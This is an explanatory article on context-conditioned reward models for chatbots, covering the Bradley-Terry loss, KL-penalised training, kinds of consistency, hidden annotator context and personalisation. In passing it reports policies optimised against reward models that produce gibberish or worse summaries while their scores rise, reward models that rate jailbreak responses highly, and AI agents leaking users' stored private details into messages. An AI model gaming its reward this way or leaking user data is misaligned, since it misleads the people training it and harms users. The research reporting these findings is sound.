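# Reward models that compare responses within a shared context, and why their pairwise judgements must be consistent

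## What a context-conditioned reward model is

A reward model is a program that gives a piece of text a numerical score, with higher scores for better text. Companies that build chatbots use reward models mainly in training, to steer a language model (a neural network that writes text one fragment at a time) towards answers that people like. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so developers collect judgements of answers and fit the scoring rule to them.

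Most of these judgements are comparisons. A labeller, usually a person but sometimes another AI system, sees a request with two responses and marks the better one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, write each record as a triplet of a context x, the winning response and the losing response. They justify the format in the usual way, saying that people find it far easier to choose between two answers than to give either one a calibrated score.

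A context-conditioned reward model is a function r(x, y) that scores a response y in a context x. The context is whatever stays fixed while the labeller compares responses, which includes the prompt and any added criterion, scenario or user profile. The model needs the context because the better response can depend on it. For example, a six-year-old who asks why the sky is blue is better served by an explanation about sunlight bouncing around in the air, while a physics student is better served by one about the wavelength dependence of Rayleigh scattering. A model that scored responses without the context would rank the two explanations the same way for both readers, and so would be wrong for one of them. A context-conditioned model can score the same text high in one context and low in another. Nearly every reward model for chatbots meets this definition, since its input includes at least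 the prompt, but these models differ in how much else x contains.

### A language model with a single output

The last layer of an ordinary language model scores every possible next token (word or word fragment). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI researchers removed that layer from a model already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, then trained the resulting model to take in a prompt and a response and output a single number. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the same construction in terms of what is added, a linear layer with random starting weights that outputs the number.

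To score a response, the program joins the context x and the response y into one sequence and runs the network over it once. The network computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each token. The score r(x, y) is a weighted sum of the hidden state at the last token that isn't padding, by which point a left-to-right model has processed the whole sequence. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, implements this weighted sum, called the score head, in a single line of code and remarks that most of the difficulty lies in preparing the data.

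Several generations of language models have been used with this design. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) starts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters, adds a linear predictor to the last hidden layer, and trains for one pass over the data because longer training brought no gain. InstructGPT had earlier used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, partly to save computation and partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), reward models range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally perform better on new material.

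### From two scores to a probability and a loss

The labels are choices and the model produces scores, so training needs a rule that connects them. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = σ( r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Here it is applied to the reward gap, which is the difference between the two responses' scores in the same context. This gap equals the log odds that a labeller will choose y1. An older form of the model gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that the first beats the second to p1 / (p1 + p2). Setting p = e^r turns one form into the other.

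Training then looks for the network weights under which the observed choices are most probable. For a single labelled pair, with y+ the winner and y− the loser, the log loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y+) − r(x, y−) )

and the training program minimises its average over the dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it compactly: training a reward model is logistic regression on reward differences.

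Suppose the model scores one response 2.0 and the other 1.0. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.731. The loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313 if the labeller prefers the first response and −log 0.269 = 1.313 if they prefer the second. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same figures, because only the gap enters the calculation.

The size of the correction depends on the slope of the loss with respect to the gap, which has magnitude 1 − σ(gap). For the pair above, this weight is 0.269 if the label agrees with the model and 0.731 if the label is reversed. The weight is 0.5 at a gap of zero and approaches 1 for pairs that the model confidently ranks opposite to the label, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide* is not quite right when it describes the gradient as largest where the two scores are similar. A mislabelled pair therefore has the most weight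 when the model is confident in the correct ranking.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one interpretation of the probability 0.731. Each response has a fixed true value in its context. Each labeller adds a personal bias to each value and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, a labeller drawn at random chooses y1 with the Bradley-Terry probability. If the difference follows a standard normal distribution instead, the result is the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model, in which the same score gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.841. The probability therefore depends on an assumption about how people disagree as well as on the two scores.

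### Where the formula comes from

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, though Ernst Zermelo had used the same idea in 1929 to rank chess players. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) brought it into modern machine learning. People watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one, and the difference in predicted reward had the same role as a difference in Elo points in chess. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the approach to text, and later work used it for summarisation and instruction-following.

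The move to text changed the statistical problem. In a league, a modest number of players meet repeatedly. Sun and colleagues cite a public chatbot arena in which 130 models had played over 1.7 million matches, more than 26,000 each on average, which is ample for estimating one strength per player. Preference data for reward models typically contain each response in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 labels. That is far too little data to estimate a separate strength for every response, and such estimates wouldn't apply to new responses anyway. The reward model instead computes the score from the text, so what it learns from one comparison can
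 carry over to other responses with similar features. How well it does so is an empirical question.

### What happens to the score

The simplest use of a context-conditioned reward model is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n responses to the same context, the reward model scores each, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. This changes no weights, and the result depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses within that context.

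The other main use is reinforcement learning, in which the score serves as the signal for changing the language model itself. Write π for the model in training, π_ref for a frozen copy of the model it started from, and π(y | x) for the probability that π produces response y in context x. The standard objective is to choose π so as to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

with contexts x drawn from a set of prompts and responses y drawn from π. The KL term, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over the responses π writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π drifts away. A larger β holds π closer to its starting point.

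*Learning to summarize from human feedback* uses the penalty to keep the output varied and to keep π from writing text too unlike the reward model's training data. An earlier experiment suggests that the second purpose matters more. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the researchers trained a model without the penalty against a mock reward, a sentiment model standing in for human labels. The output was gibberish ("easily easily easily!"), yet its mean score reached about +8.0. Adding a separate bonus for varied output did not fix the problem. In the summarisation work, labellers preferred the summaries produced by light optimisation against the reward model, but further optimisation made the summaries worse, until the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

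Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, while the penalised objective also depends on the size of the gaps between them, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only be right up to a monotonic transformation, meaning any rescaling that preserves the order. This is true for best-of-n but not for the penalised objective. Adding the same number to every score in one context affects neither use.

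### Scoring responses separately or reading both at once

This kind of reward model scores one response at a time, and two responses are then compared by subtracting their scores. The main alternative is a judge, a language model that is given the question and both answers in its prompt and instructed to name the better one. Lambert reprints a well-known judge prompt, which asks for a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie.

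Separate scoring takes less computation when there are many candidates. The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and nine responses make 36 pairs. The reward model needs only nine runs to cover those pairs, while a pairwise judge would need at least 36. However, separate scores can miss a fine difference. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study of reward models for image generation, gives the example of two edited images that both follow the instruction and both score high, though one blends into its surroundings better. The researchers addressed this by training on pairs while still scoring each image alone in use. This combination is common in their field. Of the eight image reward models they tabulate, five score only single candidates, two can do either and one works only on pairs.

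Subtracting scores also makes the judgements consistent. Swapping the two responses only changes the sign of the difference, so the same response wins. If response A outscores B and B outscores C, then A must also outscore C. A judge that reads both responses together need not have either property, and real judges violate both. However, one score per response cannot represent preferences that really are cyclic, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

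### Four meanings of consistency

Writers on preference learning use "consistent" for several properties that have little to do with one another.

An estimation method is *statistically consistent* if its estimate converges on the true value as data accumulate. If 73.1% of labellers prefer y1 to y2 in context x, the probability that such a method predicts for that pair will approach 0.731. Pukdee and colleagues prove a result of this kind for the Bradley-Terry loss, provided that some model in the family matches the true preferences.

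*Order consistency* is agreement between the model's ranking and the true one. Suppose a model scores two responses 9.0 and 1.0, when their true values are 2.0 and 1.0. It ranks them correctly, even though its scores imply a preference probability of 0.9997 and the true probability is 0.731. Nobody observes the true ranking, so Sun and colleagues start from agreement with noisy labels and prove that if the model matches enough of them, its order is mostly right. Their bound requires it to match more than 85% of the labels. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and probably no model could meet this condition on similar data.

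*Swap consistency* means that a judge picks the same response when the order of the two responses is reversed. A judge that picks whichever of the two comes first is not swap-consistent.

*Transitivity* means that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A judge violates transitivity if it prefers a short poem to a long one, the long one to a limerick, and the limerick to the short poem.

Anyone can check swap consistency and transitivity without knowing which response is better, so they are convenient but weak tests. The larger reward model in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* satisfied both by construction but was still biased towards longer summaries. It scored improved but shorter versions of summaries above the originals only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred them 76.4% of the time.

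A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. Under the Bradley-Terry model, only the gap between two rewards is identifiable from comparison labels. Unlimited labels on the pair from the worked example would fix the gap at 1, but they couldn't distinguish scores of 2.0 and 1.0 from scores of 102 and 101. The InstructGPT team therefore had to choose a zero point, and before reinforcement learning they shifted the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0.

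## Deciding what the context should contain

A prompt often leaves open which of two responses is better. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) put agreement between human annotators on such comparisons as low as 65%, where chance would give 50%. Careless labelling accounts for some of the disagreement, but often two annotators picture different people behind the same prompt, such as a child and a physics student who both ask why the sky is blue. Pitis and colleagues borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement basic if it applies under all conceivable circumstances. Most preference labels are probably not basic, because some further fact about the user would reverse them. An annotator who lacks that fact has to guess it, and the training data does not record that the label depends on a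 guess.

A developer can supply the missing fact in several forms. A criterion is a sentence naming the feature that counts. For an essay defending pineapple on pizza, one criterion might be the use of nutritional and historical facts and another the coverage of the effect on the food industry, and a different essay would be better under each. A scenario describes the situation behind the request, such as a pupil's project for a nutrition class, and the reader has to work out what matters. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the developer of a product attaches to every conversation. A user profile describes one person and applies to everything that person asks.

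A narrower context does more to determine which of two responses is better. When Pitis and colleagues tested models on pairs of responses whose ranking reverses with the context, criteria generally helped most, then scenarios, then profiles. But each prompt needs its own criterion, while one profile can be reused for thousands of prompts.

The context can also contain people's judgements of other responses. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected annotations of how AI agents handle private information, including labels for leaks and written reasons. During training, their reward model reads the annotations of two reference responses to a prompt before it compares new responses to that prompt. This keeps the annotators' reasons, which ordinary reward-model training discards, but it works only for prompts that somebody has already annotated.

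### Error given the context, and error in guessing it

Pitis and colleagues analyse the problem with an intent-utility formalism. An intent i stands for everything the user wants from a response, and a utility u(i, y) scores response y against it. An annotator with intent i in mind prefers y1 to y2 with probability σ( u(i, y1) − u(i, y2) ), which is the Bradley-Terry model with the intent in place of the prompt. The prompt x only narrows the intent down to a distribution p(i | x), and adding a context z narrows it further. The possible contexts divide the intents into separate groups, and p(z | x) is the probability that the intent behind prompt x falls in group z. The utility of a response to the bare prompt is the average over these groups:

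u(x, y) = Σ_z p(z | x) · u((x, z), y)

Reward gaps average in the same way. For a given prompt and pair of responses, write p_z for p(z | x) and Δ_z for the true gap in context z, so that the overall gap is Δ = Σ p_z Δ_z. A model has its own estimates of both, p̂_z and Δ̂_z, which combine to give Δ̂ = Σ p̂_z Δ̂_z. Subtracting one from the other, then adding and subtracting Σ p_z Δ̂_z, gives

Δ − Δ̂ = Σ p_z (Δ_z − Δ̂_z) + Σ (p_z − p̂_z) Δ̂_z

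The absolute value of a sum is never more than the sum of the absolute values, so

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p_z |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |p_z − p̂_z| |Δ̂_z|

The first sum is the error in comparing the responses once the context is known. The second is the error in guessing the context, with each mistake weighted by the size of the gap it affects.

Suppose a prompt has two possible contexts with true weights 0.7 and 0.3, and gaps of +2 and −3. The true gap is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = +0.5, so the first response is better on average. A model that has both gaps right but weights the contexts equally computes 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 and ranks the responses in the wrong order. The first sum in the bound is then zero and the second is 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.0, which equals the error. The ranking flips once the inferred weight of the first context falls below 0.6. If the gaps were +2 and +3, the same weighting error would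 only move the estimate from 2.3 to 2.5, although the bound would still be 1.0. Errors in inferring the context therefore matter most when the better response differs between contexts.

Often there is a single true context c, and the system guesses one context ĉ. The bound then becomes |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|. In the example, if the system assigns a user from the second context to the first, it would use a gap of +2 when the true gap is −3, an error of 5.

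How much the context should contain is a trade-off between the error in inferring it and the error in comparing the responses. With no added context, there is nothing to infer, and all the error lies in the comparison. At the other extreme, the context could name the preferred response, which would make the comparison trivial but make inferring the context as hard as writing the best answer. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that the trade-off is smooth between these extremes, and that people might do better to spend some of their labelling time describing contexts instead of ranking responses to ambiguous prompts.

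The bound is algebraic and holds for any division into contexts, useful or not, so it doesn't show that the two errors together are smaller than the error of a model that works from the prompt alone. The case for explicit context therefore depends on whether people or programs can infer contexts accurately, and on what goes wrong when no context is given.

### What a model learns when the context is missing

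A reward model can prefer the response with the lower average utility if nobody records which group each annotator belongs to. For example, 60% of annotators might have a utility gap of +3 between the first and second responses to a prompt, while the other 40% have a gap of −6. The larger group then chooses the first response 95.3% of the time and the smaller group 0.2% of the time, so the pooled labels favour it 57% of the time. The Bradley-Terry loss fits the gap that reproduces this percentage, about +0.29, although the mean gap is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 6 = −0.6. Collecting more labels will not change the model's preference.

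This happens because the logistic function is almost flat at large gaps. If the smaller group's gap doubled to −12, the mean gap would fall to −3.0, but those annotators already choose the second response nearly every time, so the fitted gap would stay at about +0.29. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) derive the general pattern for utilities that are weighted sums of features. When feature differences between responses follow a normal distribution, the fitted weights point in the same direction as an average of the annotators' own weights in which each annotator counts in proportion to the variance of their choices. That variance is highest for annotators who waver and close to zero for those with very strong preferences.

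*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for any information that affects the labels but isn't given to the reward model. One example is the annotator's identity. Another is the labelling criterion, when a developer merges comparisons labelled for helpfulness with comparisons labelled for harmlessness and doesn't keep track of which is which. The paper proves that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count.

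The Borda count is a voting rule from the eighteenth century. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate receives one point for every rival below it on each ballot. Suppose 60 voters rank three responses in the order A, B, C and 40 rank them in the order B, C, A. A gets two points from each of the 60 voters, for a total of 120. B gets one point from each of the 60 and two from each of the 40, for a total of 140, and C gets 40. B wins, although 60 of the 100 voters prefer A to B. Without C, A wins by 60 to 40.

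For a reward model, the Borda count of a response is the average probability that it beats another response to the same prompt. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a model flexible enough to give each response any score. With only two responses, the rule is a majority vote among the labels, as in the 57% example.

Because the count depends on the rivals, the ranking depends on which responses the developer happened to sample. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally common types of user and three responses:

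| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Raising the third response's share of the samples from 2% to 4% moves the first response above the second in the Borda ranking, even with unlimited data. With rewards estimated from real opinions on 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, changing how often each answer option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136.

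Siththaranjan and colleagues show that hidden context is harmless when it adds independent random variation of the same kind to every response, because the learned order then matches the order of average utility. It causes problems when it matters much more for some responses than for others. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, the US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to score that information low, which seriously harms the few users who need it.

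No training method can fix this in general from pooled comparisons alone, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons do not determine which response has the higher average utility. Any fix needs a further assumption, such as utilities that spread symmetrically around their mean. Aouad and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, replacing the usual loss with one that counts only whether the model matches each label recovers the right order. The utilities in the 60/40 example are not symmetric, and this method would also choose the first response.

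The damage in experiments has been moderate. Aouad and colleagues used simulated annotators modelled on real people, and found that standard training disagreed with the population's average preference on 12% of comparisons, while their method disagreed on 8%. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of user, who wanted long, short and medium-length text respectively. A reward model trained on pooled labels still agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, while one trained on labels that all three types shared agreed on 93.9%.

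It is also debatable whether the average is the right target. A gap of −6 means that an annotator picks the second response 99.8% of the time. This measures how reliably they choose, and it measures how much they care only if the Bradley-Terry model also describes the strength of people's preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving great weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and Shirali and colleagues call the choice of averaging rule a social and policy question. With pooled labels, the training loss determines the averaging rule before anyone has discussed it, which is a practical problem.

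### Explicit contexts, reward distributions and user vectors

A model with explicit context lets the developer decide how to handle groups that disagree. Given gaps of +3 and −6 and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the developer can take the average, hold a vote, or serve each group its preferred response. People can also read the context and correct it. However, each context gets fewer labels. If 50,000 comparisons are spread evenly over 1,000 profiles, each profile gets only 50. A model that reads contexts as text can apply what it learns from one context to another, but only to the extent that it understands the text.

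When the user hasn't written a profile, the system has to infer one. Pitis and colleagues invented five profiles, had GPT-4 Turbo label comparisons as each person would, and then had it reconstruct the profiles from some of those labels. A reward model given no profile predicted the remaining labels with 52.8% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 63.7% with profiles inferred from two labels and 76.2% with profiles inferred from 32, compared with 80.3% with the true profiles. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the same model produced the labels and inferred the profiles, and each imaginary person's tastes came from a short description. Even so, accuracy for one of the five profiles rose only from 53.0% to 60.5%.

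Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single score. In one version the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that the first response wins is

Φ( (μ1 − μ2) / √(s1² + s2²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large s is a sign that something missing from the input affects how people judge the response. They tested this on a public dataset in which annotators had labelled half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The share of the variation in reward that the text itself explained was 0.89 for the helpfulness half and 0.77 for the harmlessness half, but only 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the mixture without being told of it.

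The spread of the distribution can also make a system more cautious. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A distributional model did so for 32.1% when it scored each response by the mean of its distribution. Scoring by the bottom 1% instead cut the rate to 13.4% and left accuracy on helpfulness at 66.2%, two points below the ordinary model's.

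Modelling reward as a distribution requires no extra labels or personal data, but it doesn't determine which response to give a particular user. The formula also treats the two rewards as independent, so the model cannot represent that the people who like one response are the ones who dislike the other. Shirali and colleagues prove that no estimator in a broad class covering most practical methods can recover the variance of a reward gap across users from anonymous labels, so the reported spread must depend partly on the assumed shape of the distribution. The spread is more useful as a warning that users may disagree than as a substitute for context.

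A third design learns a short vector of numbers for each user. In a common form, the reward for user u is

r_u(x, y) = w_u1 · f_1(x, y) + … + w_uk · f_k(x, y)

where all users share the features f and each has their own k weights. A new user then requires estimates of only k numbers. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026), which examines when such data determine the shared features, finds that the users themselves must be diverse. If no two users differ in how they weigh some quality, their labels may not separate it from the others.

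The main difficulty is that each user provides few comparisons. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) notes that a separate model for each user overfits this small sample, while a single shared model misses individual preferences. It therefore trains a common starting point from which a few steps of further training on a user's comparisons produce a good personal model. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) keeps a measure of uncertainty for each user. *PerSPL* (2026) adds a shared pool of unlabelled responses, for which the reward model generates labels for each user. This makes more use of limited data, but if the model misreads a user early on, the labels it generates could reinforce the error.

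A model given a user's past choices may not use them. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) reversed the labels on the past comparisons in the input, so that they described a person with exactly opposite tastes, and the reward models' scores hardly changed. The paper proposes adjusting a small set of the model's weights to each user's comparisons as the model reads them. Greater general ability doesn't seem to solve the problem. On the test *Personalized RewardBench* (April 2026), the strongest general-purpose model tried, Gemini-3-Flash, stayed below 76% accuracy in each of the three domains, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters beat a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family in all of them.

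Both profiles and user vectors require a system to keep information about individuals. A written profile is easier than a vector for the user to check and correct, but it is also easier to leak because outsiders can read it. Tamber and colleagues built scenarios in which agents had access to a user's stored memories and earlier search results, and found that current models put sensitive details from them into outgoing messages. They kept only scenarios where a leak occurred, so the work shows how such leaks happen but doesn't measure how common they are. A reward model outputs only a number, but the language model it trains may see the same profile and could leak it. This risk is a reason to prefer the narrowest context that settles the comparison. For example, a criterion that favours simple language can serve much the same purpose as a profile recording that the user has a reading disability.

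### Whether labels can reveal hidden groups

If nobody recorded the context, looking for groups of annotators in the labels can fail to recover it when each person labels only one pair, as *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) shows. Suppose half the population weighs the features of a response by a vector β and the other half by −β. For any two responses, the pooled labels split 50–50 whatever β is, so labels from two strongly opposed groups look the same as labels from a population with no preferences (β = 0).

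Asking people to choose the best of three responses can distinguish two opposed camps of equal size from indifferent annotators. If one camp scores the responses 3, 0 and −3 and the other scores them −3, 0 and 3, the pooled choices are about 48%, 5% and 48%, whereas indifferent annotators would pick each response a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that such choices determine the whole distribution of preferences, given enough variety in the responses and no link between who the annotators are and what they see. In a simulation with two opposed personalities and a third, however, three-way choices raised accuracy only from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposed personalities and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other, and lowered it from 65.1% to 63.4% for the third. Models trained with the true group labels reached 71% to 77%.

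Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that if exactly two groups each follow a Bradley-Terry model over the same five or more items, the pooled probabilities from ordinary pairwise comparisons almost always determine both sets of scores and the sizes of the groups. Five items give ten pairwise probabilities for nine unknowns, while four items give six for seven, which makes the requirement of five plausible. The result does not contradict the example of the opposed camps, because "almost always" allows exceptions that occupy zero volume in the parameter space. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, calls this generic identifiability, in contrast to strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions apart from swapping the names of the groups. The theorem is of limited help with chatbot data, because most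 responses appear in a single comparison and the pooled probabilities are unknown.

Asking the same person twice is a more direct approach. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) separate lasting differences between people from random wavering and from forced choices by annotators who have no preference. Anonymous forced choices show only the overall balance. With repeated labels from the same person, we can identify the lasting differences, and letting annotators abstain shows how often they have no preference.

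In the 60/40 example, two annotators drawn at random would disagree 49% of the time, but one annotator asked twice would give different answers only about 6% of the time. If every annotator instead had the fitted gap of +0.29, both rates would be 49%. The difference between the two rates therefore measures how much of the disagreement a better context could explain. People may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would inflate the estimate, so the second request should come well after the first.

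Shirali and colleagues need even less information. They use pairs of labels known to come from the same person to estimate how much reward gaps vary between users and to partly correct the training objective. All these methods require the dataset to record which labels came from the same annotator, and a developer who discards that record can't reconstruct it later.

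## Choosing a training loss that recovers the preferences

Developers usually require a training loss to produce statistically consistent probabilities. The Bradley-Terry loss does this if the preferences have a certain structure. A common alternative, training a classifier to tell winners from losers, also needs a further condition that is easy to violate without noticing. Some researchers argue that the probabilities hardly matter as long as the ranking is right.

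### What a set of comparisons contains

To ask whether a loss recovers the true preferences, one needs a definition of them that doesn't assume that true scores exist. Pukdee and colleagues start from the data. Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that a record drawn at random has context x, winner y and loser y′. The conditional preference distribution is

ω(y ≻ y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / ( P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y) )

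This is the share of comparisons between y and y′ in context x that y wins. It is defined for any source of labels, including an AI labeller or a crowd of people with no stable scores in mind, but only for pairs that occur in the data. The comparison distribution is a separate quantity that measures how often each pair occurs, regardless of which response wins.

A loss can satisfy this definition even when the labels are faulty. In the example of the two groups of annotators with gaps of +3 and −6, ω is the pooled 57%, and a loss can recover this figure exactly while ranking the responses in the opposite order to their average utility. Consistency in this sense protects only against errors in fitting the labels, so the choice of context has to deal with faults in the labels themselves.

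### When a Bradley-Terry model can match the data

Pukdee and colleagues prove that some Bradley-Terry model reproduces ω exactly if and only if there is a positive function h such that

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

for every pair that occurs in the data. The left side is the odds that y beats y′. Under the Bradley-Terry model these odds are e raised to the reward gap, so h = e^r satisfies the condition. In the other direction, r = log h gives the scores.

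For any three responses A, B and C, the condition requires the odds of A over C to equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. If A beats B 73.1% of the time and B beats C 73.1% of the time, each pair has odds of 2.72, so A must beat C with odds of 7.39, or 88.1% of the time. If labellers choose A over C only 75% of the time, no Bradley-Terry model fits their preferences, even though those preferences contain no cycle and clearly rank the responses A, B, C.

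A second result concerns how the data came about. If the winner and the loser are drawn independently of each other given the context, the winner from a distribution p₊ and the loser from p₋, then a Bradley-Terry model always fits, with the score

r(x, y) = log( p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) )

Developers can arrange this by having a strong model write all the winners and a weak model write all the losers. Suppose the strong model uses a bulleted list in 60% of its answers and the weak model in 20%. A winner with a list is then paired with a loser without one in 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of records, and the reverse happens in 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%. Lists therefore win 48 / 56 = 85.7% of the comparisons between the two styles. The formula gives the same answer, since the score is log 3 with a list and log 0.5 without one, a gap of log 6. The fit is exact, but nobody has judged whether lists make an answer better.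 The reward model has learned to recognise which model wrote the text, which is useful only to the extent that authorship predicts quality.

The converse of this theorem is weaker. If a Bradley-Terry model fits, then some dataset with independent winners and losers has the same ω, but winners and losers in the actual dataset may be dependent. They are dependent in ordinary preference data, where a labeller picks the better of two sampled responses, because a mediocre winner suggests a poor loser. This is true even if every label follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

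Pukdee and colleagues warn about winners made by editing losers, as when an annotator corrects a mistake in a response and the dataset records the corrected version as the winner. Each winner then depends strongly on its own loser, which they take as a sign that the Bradley-Terry model may be misspecified, meaning that no model of this form matches the true preferences. Ordinary labels also produce dependence, so dependence alone doesn't prove misspecification. Statistical tests for conditional independence exist, but Pukdee and colleagues expect them to be hard to apply to data as complex as text. A more definite problem arises if the edited version always wins. Then ω equals 1, which would require an infinite reward gap, so the loss keeps falling as the model pushes the scores apart. The model can do this by detecting traces of editing instead of the mistakes.

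### What training finds when no exact fit exists

The Bradley-Terry loss has a sensible target even when the model is wrong. Take all the records that involve one pair in one context. Some have y as the winner and the others have y′, in proportions ω and 1 − ω. If the model predicts that y wins with probability q, the average loss over these records is

−ω log q − (1 − ω) log(1 − q)

This is the cross-entropy between the two probabilities. It equals the entropy of ω, which no choice of model can change, plus the KL divergence from the model's prediction to ω. Summing over pairs, Pukdee and colleagues obtain

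loss = constant + Z · average of KL( ω ‖ q )

where the average weights each pair by how often it occurs and Z is a fixed positive number. Minimising the loss therefore means finding the Bradley-Terry model closest to ω in KL divergence. For a pair with ω = 0.731, the average loss is 0.582 at a gap of 1, 0.693 at a gap of 0 and 0.665 at a gap of 2. The 0.582 is the entropy, and the excesses of 0.111 and 0.083 are the divergences. If a Bradley-Terry model fits every pair, the total divergence can reach zero, and the fitted probabilities then equal ω on essentially every pair that the data cover.

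If no model fits every pair, the fitted probabilities depend on how often each pair appears in the training data. In the example with A, B and C, equal numbers of comparisons for each pair give fitted probabilities of 67.3% for A over B, 67.3% for B over C and 80.8% for A over C, all of which are wrong. If comparisons between A and C are very rare, the fitted probabilities are 73.1% for the other two pairs and 88.1% for A over C. Even unlimited labels don't remove the discrepancy, and neither fit is more correct without a decision about which pairs matter.

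At the minimum of the loss, the fitted model predicts the correct total number of wins for each response, even where it is wrong about individual pairs. This explains why the Bradley-Terry ranking followed the Borda count when every pair was equally common. Pukdee and colleagues also used this property to design a test. They took 16 items that served as both contexts and responses, with true scores between −1 and 1, and created two sets of preferences. The first set followed the Bradley-Terry model. In the second, they shifted the probabilities around loops of three responses, favouring A over B, B over C and C over A, so that each response gained as many wins as it lost. Both sets therefore have the same closest Bradley-Terry model.

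| | 128 comparisons | 32,768 comparisons | 131,072 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score error, Bradley-Terry preferences | 0.242 | 0.102 | 0.098 |
| Score error, altered preferences | 0.253 | 0.103 | 0.073 |
| Probability error, Bradley-Terry preferences | 6.9 points | 2.9 points | 2.8 points |
| Probability error, altered preferences | 10.2 points | 7.2 points | 6.6 points |

With the altered preferences, the scores kept approaching those of the closest Bradley-Terry model, while the error in the probabilities fell much more slowly. In theory, the probability error should level off at the average size of the alteration. It was still falling slightly at the largest sample, so the experiment supports the idea that the error levels off but doesn't show at what value.

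One could avoid the Bradley-Terry assumption by fitting a model of the whole record, including how winners and losers are written, and calculating ω from that model. Pukdee and colleagues show that this also recovers ω if the chosen model family contains the true distribution. But this approach requires a good model of all the text in the dataset, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss only requires modelling which of two texts is better.

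### Ranking losses and win/lose classifiers

A simpler-looking approach is to split up the pairs, label each response "won" or "lost", and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the context and that one response. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, explain what can go wrong. They studied language modelling, where x is the preceding text and y is the next word, but the same mathematics applies to reward models.

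They consider models of the form

p(y | x) = exp( s(x, y) ) / Z(x)

where s is a score and the normalising constant Z(x) is the sum of exp( s(x, y) ) over all possible y. This sum is expensive when there are many words. Noise contrastive estimation avoids it by mixing the real next word with K words drawn from a known noise distribution p_N and training the model to find the real one. A ranking loss asks which of the K + 1 candidates is real. A binary classification loss takes each candidate alone and asks whether it is real or noise.

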